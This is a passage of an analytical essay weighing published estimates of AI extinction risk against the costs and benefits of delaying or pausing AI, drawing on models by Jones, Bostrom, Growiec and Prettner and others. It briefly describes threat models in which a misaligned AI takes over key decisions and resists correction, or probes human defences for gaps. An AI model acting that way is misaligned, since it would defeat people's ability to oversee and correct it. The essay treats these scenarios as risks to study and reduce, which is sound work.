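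Perhaps Cowen meant that things rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume that AI won't. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would call it safe just because no starship had ever killed us. No major invention since farming has wiped out humanity, but by Alexander's account each more intelligent human species has wiped out the one before it. Deciding which comparison fits AI requires an argument, and Cowen hadn't given one.

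Or he may have meant that catastrophe is only one possibility among many, since the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders short of fuel. But the length of such a list depends on how finely we divide the possibilities, so thinking of more reasons for the starship's visit doesn't make it safer.

The last version is to treat a danger's probability as zero until somebody proves the danger is real. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, although nobody had yet looked for any.

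Alexander put his own estimate at 33% and complained that "distant possibility" could mean anything from 1% to 33%. He also argued that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability, and that any other number needs a specific case. This rule has the same weakness as counting scenarios. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't each have a 50% chance, because at most one of them is true. So complete ignorance justifies neither 50% nor zero. Alexander doesn't need the rule to make his main point, which is that Cowen treated his own uncertainty as if it supported a low number.

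Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* disputes the claim that nobody can predict such things. Aschenbrenner recalls that a year earlier Cowen had been just as dismissive of forecasts that very capable AI might come soon, and had been wrong. He adds that the people who predicted the progress correctly were often the ones building the systems, and that many of them were now worried that they didn't know how to control what they were building.

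This is a fair criticism of Cowen's record, but it doesn't show that the builders are right about catastrophe. Predicting how fast a technology improves is different from predicting whether people will lose control of it, and there is no sign in FRI's settled questions that skill at short-run forecasting is linked to any particular view of long-run risk.

Aschenbrenner put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 5% over the next twenty years. He compared AI to the pandemic, when people argued about how much to lock down while the real gains came from vaccines. He wanted a very large programme of research on controlling AI and independent testing of new models before release. He opposed a six-month pause at that time because he thought laboratories would use it to prepare bigger training runs, and too few people were doing useful safety research for the extra months to help much. He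 thought a pause might be worthwhile later, once more such research was under way or if testers found an imminent danger. Unlike Cowen, he gave both a probability and a reason to expect little risk reduction from a pause, so a reader can dispute each separately.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful case against such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments using them to justify costly restrictions, because a government must be able to explain its reasons to the people it restricts. They don't object to people making forecasts or to companies using them.

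They describe three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Another is to work from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has such a theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, and estimates based on it vary widely. In the FRI tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave estimates of extinction between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

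The tournament's organisers would accept some of this. A few months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that data on deaths from today's AI would not help. Any trend would probably imply a tiny risk, but it would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear.

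Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good forecasting record is little reason to trust someone's estimates of small probabilities. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below a floor, ε, of 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events. On those events, the usual logarithmic scoring rule penalises the second forecaster by about ε on average, so their average scores over all events differ by about ε². Luck shifts an average over N forecasts by about 1/√N, so the difference becomes visible only when N reaches about 1/ε⁴. For a floor of 1%, that is a hundred million forecasts, or about a trillion under another common rule, the Brier score.

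So no track record can show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million. The argument is much weaker against the larger estimates. By the same rough formula, about 600 forecasts would be enough to expose a forecaster who never went below 20%. A worried forecaster with a good record therefore doesn't habitually give 20% to things that almost never happen. He might still be wrong about AI in particular, where Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the lack of similar events holds.

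They also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate has become a sign of belonging among people who work on AI safety. They dismiss surveys that average many researchers' answers, and mention critics' complaint that too many people didn't reply to the best-known one, by AI Impacts. (Aschenbrenner cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median answer was 5–10% for extinction or something similarly bad.) They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think whoever wants restrictions must justify the number.

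They say that if any estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because research has found that trained forecasters do better than subject experts. Later results from FRI weaken this claim, since experts answering questions in their own field were as accurate as superforecasters in the tournament and made smaller mistakes about AI progress.

Hickman (2024) soon replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defending the use of probabilities for rare and unique events. She disclosed that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus, and thought such estimates could help policymakers. A summary posted by the forum's staff lists accountability among her reasons, because numbers let people see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor also think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects are useful. They object only to forecasts of extinction, which no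 one would be alive to check if they came true.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) gives three reasons why worried people struggle to produce the detailed case that critics ask for. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in full, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing enough account would also lead people to prevent the catastrophe. And most people who could write such an account would sensibly hesitate to publish it. All this may be true, but it only explains why the evidence is missing, and someone who believed in an imaginary danger could give the same reasons. We therefore shouldn't read too much into the absence of a detailed scenario, but Nielsen's reasons don't justify raising p.

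### Does refusing avoid the weighing?

A critic who opposes a one-year delay because it would cause too many deaths is claiming that the delay would reduce the risk by less than the test requires. The required reduction is largest when p is close to zero, and even then it is only about 0.76 percentage points. So this critic believes that a year's delay would reduce the risk by less than about 0.76 points, whether or not he gives a value for p. Counting lost income would raise this ceiling somewhat, and counting future people would bring it close to zero.

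The critic can defend that belief by arguing that p is below 0.76%, that a year would not make AI much safer, or that a delay would make things worse. Each of these is an estimate, though a much less precise one than "p is 7%". Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure like 7% suggests more knowledge than anyone has, but the critic only has to judge whether a value is above or below a threshold.

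The published estimates fall on both sides of it:

| Whose estimate | Estimate | Share of the risk a one-year delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic, FRI project | 0.12% | More than all of it |
| Median superforecaster, FRI tournament | 0.38% | More than all of it |
| Median AI expert, FRI tournament | 3% | 25% |
| Aschenbrenner | 5% | 14% |
| Median worried participant, FRI project | 20% | 3% |
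| Alexander | 33% | 1.5% |

These figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the tournament's are for extinction and Aschenbrenner's covers only twenty years. Still, anyone who accepts the sceptics' low estimate and counts only people alive now can reject any one-year delay without asking whether it would work, whereas anyone whose estimate is 3% or higher has to address how much a year of safety work achieves.

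Suppose a government doesn't know which group is right, so it gives some weight to the worried group and the rest to the sceptics. If it takes the FRI participants' answers on the six-month pause at face value, the pause passes the test once the weight on the worried group reaches about 3%. Taken at face value, though, the answers overstate the pause's benefit, because a world that paused would also be more cooperative. If only a tenth of the apparent benefit comes from the pause itself, the weight must reach about 28%. In both cases, someone who thinks each group equally likely to be right should favour the pause.

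Narayanan and Kapoor warn against letting a small chance of an enormous loss outweigh every other consideration, as in Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite. The calculation here uses no infinite values and leaves out future generations. But it relies on the estimates they distrust, and it omits the possibility that a pause would increase the risk, for instance by giving the lead to a less careful country. Cowen's worry about China is an argument of this kind, and a better reason to oppose a pause than his agnosticism.

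Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar claim. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this elsewhere. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, their newsletter, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. He agreed that nobody knows much, but thought this left it unclear whether to restrict AI. Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know what a particular measure would change, which they can't learn from an estimate of existential risk. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who puts the risk at 20% has not yet given a reason for a pause.

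### Resilience as a way out

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they develop this into a case for resilience, meaning policies that help society withstand harm and hold up under many assumptions. For example, stockpiling protective equipment would help as much against a natural pathogen as against one designed with AI.

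Measures like this can be justified without p. If a stockpile is worth its price because of ordinary epidemics, a government should buy it whether the danger from AI is 0.1% or 30%. Aschenbrenner's programme has some of the same appeal, since companies and their customers want controllable AI anyway.

If a measure costs more than its ordinary benefits, its value depends on how much catastrophic risk it removes. A government deciding whether to build ten times as many vaccine factories as natural epidemics justify still has to estimate that risk. Englander made a related point when he asked that policies also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. A stockpile would still help in that case, but it might be far too little.

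A government can pursue both resilience and delay, so a critic who prefers resilience instead of delay has to believe that resilience would leave too little risk for a delay to be worthwhile. This is possible. Suppose that p is 20% and a year's delay would remove a twentieth of the risk, or one percentage point. The test requires 0.61 points, so the delay is worthwhile. If better defences cut p to 10% and a year's delay would still remove a twentieth of the remaining risk, the delay would remove half a point. The test would then require 0.69 points, so going ahead would be better.

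Resilience wins in this example because it halves the risk, but whether it could do so depends on where the danger comes from. Vaccines, spare power supplies and secure computer networks should help a great deal if the main danger is people using AI to cause harm. They would help less against a superintelligence that pursued its own goals and could look for gaps in the defences. A critic can reasonably rely on resilience if he thinks such a system is unlikely, but that judgement is itself an estimate of probability.

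## How much risk would the benefits of AI justify?

A critic who accepts that AI might kill everyone but still wants to go ahead must think p is below the break-even risk. Several people have calculated that level, and their answers range from almost zero to 97%, mostly because they make different assumptions about money, long life and future people.

### Income against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) models the trade-off by imagining a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year it runs, the AI raises everyone's consumption by a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. If people survive until they switch it off, they keep their higher consumption permanently.

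To weigh the two, Jones needs a price for a year of life. He uses a figure of about $10 million for an American aged 40 who might live another 40 years, which makes $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. He calls this ratio v. One more year of AI gains g and costs δ × v, so society should keep going until

v = g / δ.

Jones sets g at 10%, five times the usual American rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. With v at 6, starting makes sense only if the yearly risk δ is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. He tries two values of δ, which he admits are "completely made up". At 2%, g/δ is 5, already below 6, so society should switch the AI off at once. At 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10.

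The ratio v rises because extra money matters less to people as they get richer, while staying alive matters as much as ever. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. Then v rises by 1 each time consumption grows about 2.7-fold, and reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, and at a 1% risk each year, the chance of extinction over that time is one in three.

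If γ is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling and v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The value of v reaches 10 when c reaches 11/7, which takes four and a half years.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 0 |
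| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 0 |

In Jones's model, risk aversion affects when society should stop using AI but not whether it should start, because every version sets the value of a year of life at six times annual consumption. The decision to start depends on whether the yearly existential risk is nearer 1% or 2%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

The acceptable risk also depends on who is choosing. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of only 2.5 when γ is 2, and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%. Jones concludes that poor people would be more willing than rich people to take the gamble. But extinction would kill everyone, so a poor country that went ahead would expose people in rich countries to a risk they would refuse, while a rich country that stopped everyone would keep poor people from taking a gamble they wanted.

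### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI, with a one-off risk that everyone dies immediately, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table gives the break-even risk in each case.

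| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite income | Infinite income, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite income justifies an extinction risk of only about 7%, because an average American already gets 6 units of satisfaction a year out of a possible 7. Infinite income would add one unit, while extinction would take away all six, so a person who would otherwise stay at 6 forever should accept at most a one-in-seven risk. Ordinary growth would supply part of the missing unit anyway, which halves the acceptable risk. With log utility, satisfaction has no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite income, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

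Extra years of life have no such ceiling. In the model, the value of the future shrinks by 2% a year, half because people die and half because of impatience (after an adjustment for births). One unit of satisfaction a year is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 units. If the death rate halves, the value shrinks by only 1.5% a year and the total rises to 1/0.015, or about 67. Giving up a quarter of 67 leaves 50, so longer lives justify a risk of up to 25% even if nobody becomes richer.

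Recent optimists about AI often don't separate the arguments from growth and medicine, which justify different levels of risk. If they rely on productivity, as Cowen's column did, they need p to be below a few per cent, unless they think people who were already more than fifty times richer would value extra money nearly as much as they do now. If they rely on medicine, they can accept a much larger p, but they have to show that AI would halve death rates and that nothing safer would.

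Jones acknowledges two limits to his calculation. It compares adopting AI with never adopting it, though he says it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further and only then apply the calculation. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that this could lower his figures.

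### Counting future people

Discounting makes future generations matter less in Jones's model. Lowering the discount rate reduces the break-even risk if AI doesn't lengthen lives and raises it if AI does. Without longer lives, and with infinite income and γ at 2, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. It approaches zero as the discount rate does, because no gain in income would make up for losing an endless future. If AI halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%, since every later generation would live longer too. Part of this rise comes from a larger population, because fewer people die while the birth rate stays the same. In a simpler example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

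So an impersonal view can support a large gamble if the alternative is never to have AI, but not if the alternative is to have AI later. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that even if only biological humans settle the stars, the galaxies near ours could hold about 10²³ people, so every second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives. He still concludes that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future could last one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as adding one percentage point to the chance of losing everything.

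By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is justified if it reduces the risk of extinction by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Whether a delay is justified therefore depends almost entirely on whether it lowers or raises that risk. A critic who counts future people equally has to argue that a pause would make extinction more likely, for instance through war or some other technology. The deaths that would occur during the pause are not enough to justify rejecting it.

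That possibility limits how long it makes sense to wait, even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, the best time to launch is when safety work no longer improves the odds of survival faster than other dangers reduce them. This is the same test as the earlier one for a one-year delay, with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes replacing the death rate. If that chance were 0.1%, waiting would be right as long as each year added more than about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a safe launch.

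In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also considered people who already exist. If none of them could live much beyond a normal lifespan, each would lose about 40 years to extinction, a loss he placed among other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. If some could live for thousands of years, they would have a strong interest in speed as well as safety, because they would have to survive until life-extending treatment arrived. He did not calculate the balance between speed and safety until 2026.

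### The 97% cut-off

Bostrom's 2026 paper compares humanity with a heart patient who must choose between a dangerous operation and a disease that will otherwise kill him. The simplest version of his model assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone for life the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy when

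(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the cut-off would fall to 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the two figures would be 98.6% and 66.7%.

These figures are averages. If everybody stood to gain 20 years, a person with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, while a child with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour speed. It would favour delay if years beyond about 70 added little to a life, but he rejects that view. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in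 exchange for excellent health.

In a footnote to the model, Bostrom writes that p can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. One reader pointed out a troubling consequence. Suppose that launching would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Each person has the same chances as under the 97% risk of extinction, so the model rates the two options as equally good. Almost everybody would find the certain mass killing monstrous. For anyone who cares even slightly about the future, the extinction gamble is worse still, because the other option would leave about 250 million survivors who could have descendants.

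Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also argued that killing people differs morally from allowing technology to proceed, and that the bargain would produce very unequal outcomes even if a fair lottery chose the survivors. The first reply is fair, since he goes on to more elaborate models. The other two are weaker. Someone who launches a system knowing that it will probably kill everyone is doing more than allowing technology to proceed. The gamble would produce equal outcomes in 97 cases out of 100, but only because everyone would die.

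### Discounting and the best time to launch

The 97% figure gives the year 3000 the same weight as next year. If we value each year 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years at full value, while the 40 years people expect anyway are worth about 18. The cut-off then falls to 1 − 18/33, or about 44% using unrounded values. If life after the launch is twice as good, the cut-off rises to about 72%.

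All these figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows a later launch, the danger falls by a fixed fraction of itself each year. At 10% a year, for instance, a risk of 50% becomes 45% after one year. People go on dying in the meantime. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate after it and r the speed at which the risk falls, expressed as a continuous rate. With progress of 10% a year, the formula gives 19%. If the risk is lower than that already, launching immediately is best.

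The next table gives the best delay in the simple version and, in brackets, with a 3% discount rate.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of itself | None (none) | None (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% of itself | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% of itself | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

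Discounting future years lengthens the wait before a launch, because it shrinks the reward of a life lasting centuries much more than it shrinks the loss of the next few decades. The effect reverses if life after a launch would be far better than life now, because an impatient person then wants the good years to start soon.

The first column conflicts with the earlier test for a one-year delay. At p = 20%, a year that cuts the risk by a tenth removes two percentage points, more than the 0.61 needed to pass the test. Yet in Bostrom's simple version the best delay is eight months. The results differ because, to get a life expectancy of 40 years, he assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies every year. The actual rate is about 0.75%. People mostly die in old age, so few die in the next year even when life expectancy is 40 years, and a constant death rate can't reproduce both facts.

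For short delays, the model therefore counts more than three times as many deaths as would occur. With real death rates that rise slowly as people age, the same formula gives a best delay of about a decade, instead of eight months, for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year. The risk at launch is then around 7% instead of 19%. The correction is smaller in the version with a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after launch, where the best choice for the same case changes from an immediate launch to a wait of a little over two years.

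Bostrom also allows for the fact that most people value an extra ten years more when they expect 30 than when they expect 1,390. He uses a measure of this from health economics, set at 0.26, which makes the waits somewhat longer. The correction is mild, because without discounting, a person with this degree of caution and 40 years left would still accept a 40% chance of dying today for another 40 years. Bostrom says that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Many would surely refuse at 40% too.

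His most realistic version includes the burst of safety progress he expects once researchers have the real system to study. The best pause after the system is built is then usually between a few months and a few years. If a planner could also choose how quickly to build it, the best course would often be what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means speeding up the earlier stage and then pausing briefly before release.

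The slogan's call to pause is harder to follow than its call to hurry. Any well-funded laboratory can hurry, but a pause requires restraint when competition is fiercest, and Bostrom notes that the leaders are a few months ahead of their rivals. If the pause did not happen, hurrying would have taken away years of preparation without improving safety. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong and says that his results do not by themselves support any policy.

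Medical progress could also change the best time to launch superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch and be less likely to die in that time than they would be in ten years at today's death rates. Some readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. The complaint is reasonable, because the case for launching soon assumes that there will be no other treatment for ageing.

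### What people want besides a long life

Nearly everyone wants some things that a count of their own life-years leaves out, such as a world that carries on after them. Bostrom considers love between people who are alive now. A grandmother may want a later AI launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. However, no opposing wish offsets the wish to have descendants at all.

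Even a modest concern for future generations changes the timing a great deal. One reader of the paper supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, life expectancy in Bostrom's simple version is highest with a launch after about nine years, when the risk is 19%. Giving up a tenth of that life expectancy would allow a total wait of almost 20 years, by which time the risk is about 6%.

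Bostrom told his critics that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that he would not endorse that view all things considered. He thought it might still be part of a better view, and pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people not yet conceived. One critic replied that governments also plan to store nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Both are right about governments. But caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any, and a little concern is enough to double the wait.

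The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, expected this defence and rejected it. Though he had admired Bostrom's work on existential risk, he holds him responsible for publishing the case for speed first and leaving the impersonal case for a future that may never come. The 2003 paper supplies some of that case, but without any model of safety progress. Häggström also objects that the model measures people's well-being rather than their preferences. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to be offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, and that it would be paternalistic to launch anyway on the grounds that such people misunderstand their own interests.

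Häggström's third objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This would remove the worst feature of the models, which is that a planner risks eight billion lives based on an average outcome. It would not settle the conflict between the young and the dying, because a healthy majority could vote to wait and people with a year to live would bear the consequences. But the dying would die of a disease they already have, whereas a launch would impose a new danger on people who had refused it, which most moral traditions treat as a greater wrong.

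Bostrom's p is the probability of extinction only. He says that a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals that conflict with ours, might leave many people alive, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher than his figures. Some readers argued that the possibility of survival should instead lower the acceptable risk, because a superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people could keep everyone else in servitude. A model whose worst outcome is death assigns such a future a positive value for every year people live.

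### What a planner would pay

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove it. They break the risk into four steps. The first is the probability p₁ that AI becomes able to do every economically valuable task better than people. Next comes the probability p₂ that such AI takes over the main decisions, and then the probability p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing. If the goals are sound at first, there remains a probability p₄ that they go wrong later and the AI resists correction. So the risk of doom is

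p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every step has a probability of a half, this comes to 19%. The authors illustrate several other ways to reach the same total. Their model allows explosive growth only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The chance of the good outcome is therefore p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄), which varies much more than the risk does.

| Probabilities of the four steps | Risk of doom | Chance of explosive growth that benefits people |
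|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15% | 65% |

Putting p at 15 or 20% thus does little to settle whether the gamble is worthwhile. Abundance is a third as likely as catastrophe in the first row and about four times as likely in the last. Jones and Bostrom's break-even calculations don't show this difference, because they assume that if people survive the launch, they get the full benefit.

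Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with a realistic degree of risk aversion would pay large amounts to reduce even a small risk, and might refuse to develop such AI if the risk could not fall to zero. The conclusion about refusal changes only if satisfaction has no ceiling, and even then the planner would pay a great deal for safety. Their result is stricter than Jones's 29%, but broadly similar to his figures without medical gains. Their welfare function counts consumption and humanity's survival, but not longer individual lives. They also assume the danger persists after a successful start, whereas Jones assumes it strikes once or not at all.

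Spending money on safety research, unlike delaying AI, doesn't postpone anyone's cure. In 2025 Jones argued that the method of valuing lives supports spending at least 1% of GDP on reducing the risk. The figures in his earlier paper are enough to see why. GDP per person in the United States is roughly $85,000, so 1% is about $850. If a life is worth $10 million, the spending pays for itself when it lowers each person's chance of dying by $850 ÷ $10 million, or 0.0085 percentage points. That is less than one in 10,000, without counting future generations.

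To be worthwhile, a one-year delay must remove about 0.7 percentage points of risk when p is 10%, some eighty times as much as a year of this spending must remove. Even the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, who put p at 0.12%, should support a year of the spending if it removed about a fourteenth of that risk. A critic can still doubt that money would achieve even that, especially while few people know how to do useful safety research. But to oppose both delay and spending, he needs a p far below most published sceptics' estimates, or a reason to think that safety research hardly works.

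### Which assumptions matter most

The table lists the assumptions roughly in order of how much each one changes the result. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others in that model fixed, except that the second row also uses real death rates.

| Assumption | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whose lives count | From people alive now to all future people equally | The risk that a one-year delay must remove falls from about 0.7 points to a ten-millionth of a point |
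| The alternative to launching now | From never launching to launching later, with the risk falling by a tenth a year | Bostrom's cut-off falls from 97% to about 7% |
| Extra years of life | From 1,360 to 20 | Bostrom's cut-off falls from 97% to 33% |
| Discounting | From none to 3% a year | Bostrom's cut-off falls from 97% to 44% |
| Risk aversion about income | From about 1 to 2 | Jones's break-even risk falls from 35% to 4.9% |
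| Quality of life after launch | From the same to twice as good, with 3% discounting | Bostrom's cut-off rises from 44% to 72% |
| Income gain | From 10% growth to infinite income, with γ at 2 | Jones's break-even risk rises from 4.9% to 7.1% |

If AI brought infinite income, risk aversion would rank third among the factors that determine how much risk is justified, because greater risk aversion would cut that risk from 93% to 7%. Risk aversion makes little difference between values of 2 and 3, and it matters less if AI also halves death rates. The size of the economic boom, which takes up much of the public argument, matters least unless satisfaction has no upper limit.

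Only the second row, how fast safety work reduces the danger, is something people can investigate, and laboratories could begin to measure it. Whose lives count is a moral question, and the length of life after superintelligence is a guess about medicine that nobody can check beforehand. The rate at which safety work reduces the danger determines whether someone should launch at a risk of 20% or wait ten years, and Barnett and his opponent were arguing about this rate.

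## When does an irreversible risk make waiting worthwhile?

Some people think the case for delay needs no estimate of how fast safety work reduces the danger, because extinction is permanent. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and two colleagues argued this in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). They accept that the benefits of AI would justify the risks if the risks were negligible. But they think the risks are far greater, and "since extinction is forever" they want people to develop AI slowly until existential risk falls to a level such as 0.001% per century. They point out that a new drug endangers only the patients who take it, whereas AI endangers everyone. They also think people may notice that an AI system is dangerous too late to stop it, like engineers who detect a gas leak in a rocket moments before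 it explodes.

The 0.001% target is very strict for anyone who counts only people alive now. If the test for a one-year delay is adapted to other lengths of time, lowering the risk from 10% to 0.001% would be worth a wait of up to 14 years, but lowering it from 0.1% to 0.001% would be worth only about seven weeks. The argument therefore depends on counting future people, as Hendrycks and his colleagues do. Like Bostrom in 2003, they reason that humanity could lose far more of the cosmos through extinction than through delay.

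They also assume that slow development makes AI safer. Otherwise the permanence of extinction would at most be a reason never to build AI.

### Waiting in order to learn

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of land development that destroys a natural area to explain why irreversible choices deserve extra caution. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A developer can't bring back a cleared forest if people later discover that it was worth more than the buildings, but can still build after waiting. The gain from postponing an irreversible choice until people know more is called the option value of waiting.

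Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 1% chance that it is harmful, in which case it brings no benefit and causes a permanent loss of 1,000.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 | 9.8 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, deploy only if harmless | 0.99 × 10 | 9.9 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 | −0.1 |
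| Deploy now, when people can stop the harm at a loss of 100 | 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 | 18.8 |

Waiting to learn the truth gives up half the benefit but avoids the loss, so it is worth 0.1 more than deploying now. If people learn nothing while waiting, the loss is as likely as before and half the benefit is gone, so waiting is much worse than deploying now. If people can stop the harm early, deploying now is worth almost twice as much as waiting. A permanent loss therefore favours waiting only if people would learn something in the meantime and change their plans because of it.

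Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on the chance of harm. Waiting to learn the truth is better than deploying now when the expected loss exceeds the expected benefit of one period, which in this example means a chance of harm above 0.99%. At 0.5%, deploying now is worth 14.9 and waiting 9.95. At 2%, deploying now is worth −0.4 and waiting 9.8.

Research rarely gives a complete answer. If the chance of harm is 1%, waiting beats deploying now only if researchers would detect a harmful technology more than 99% of the time. At 2%, deploying now is expected to do more harm than good, so waiting is worthwhile even if researchers would detect the harm just over half the time.

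In this example, waiting can produce a warning that leads people to give up the technology, whereas safety research aims to make it harmless. The difference is large for people alive now. Bostrom's figures are 1,400 years of life after a successful launch and 40 years without one. With those figures, real death rates and no discounting, a year's wait that made AI completely safe would be worthwhile at any p above about 0.7%. A year's wait that only revealed for certain whether AI was deadly would be worthwhile only at a p above about 19%, because people who heeded the warning would survive but lose the very long life they had hoped for. Someone who counts future generations would value the warning much more highly, since humanity would survive.

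### Learning while waiting

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) apply the idea of option value to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, disaster strikes at some unknown date and damages every sector that uses the technology. Some of these sectors can switch back, but others are stuck with it. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that there is no flaw.

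A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is at the time, how likely the sector is to be unable to switch back, and how much permanent damage it would then suffer. Under the best plan, the least vulnerable sectors switch first and the others follow as confidence grows. This holds even for a planner who is not averse to risk.

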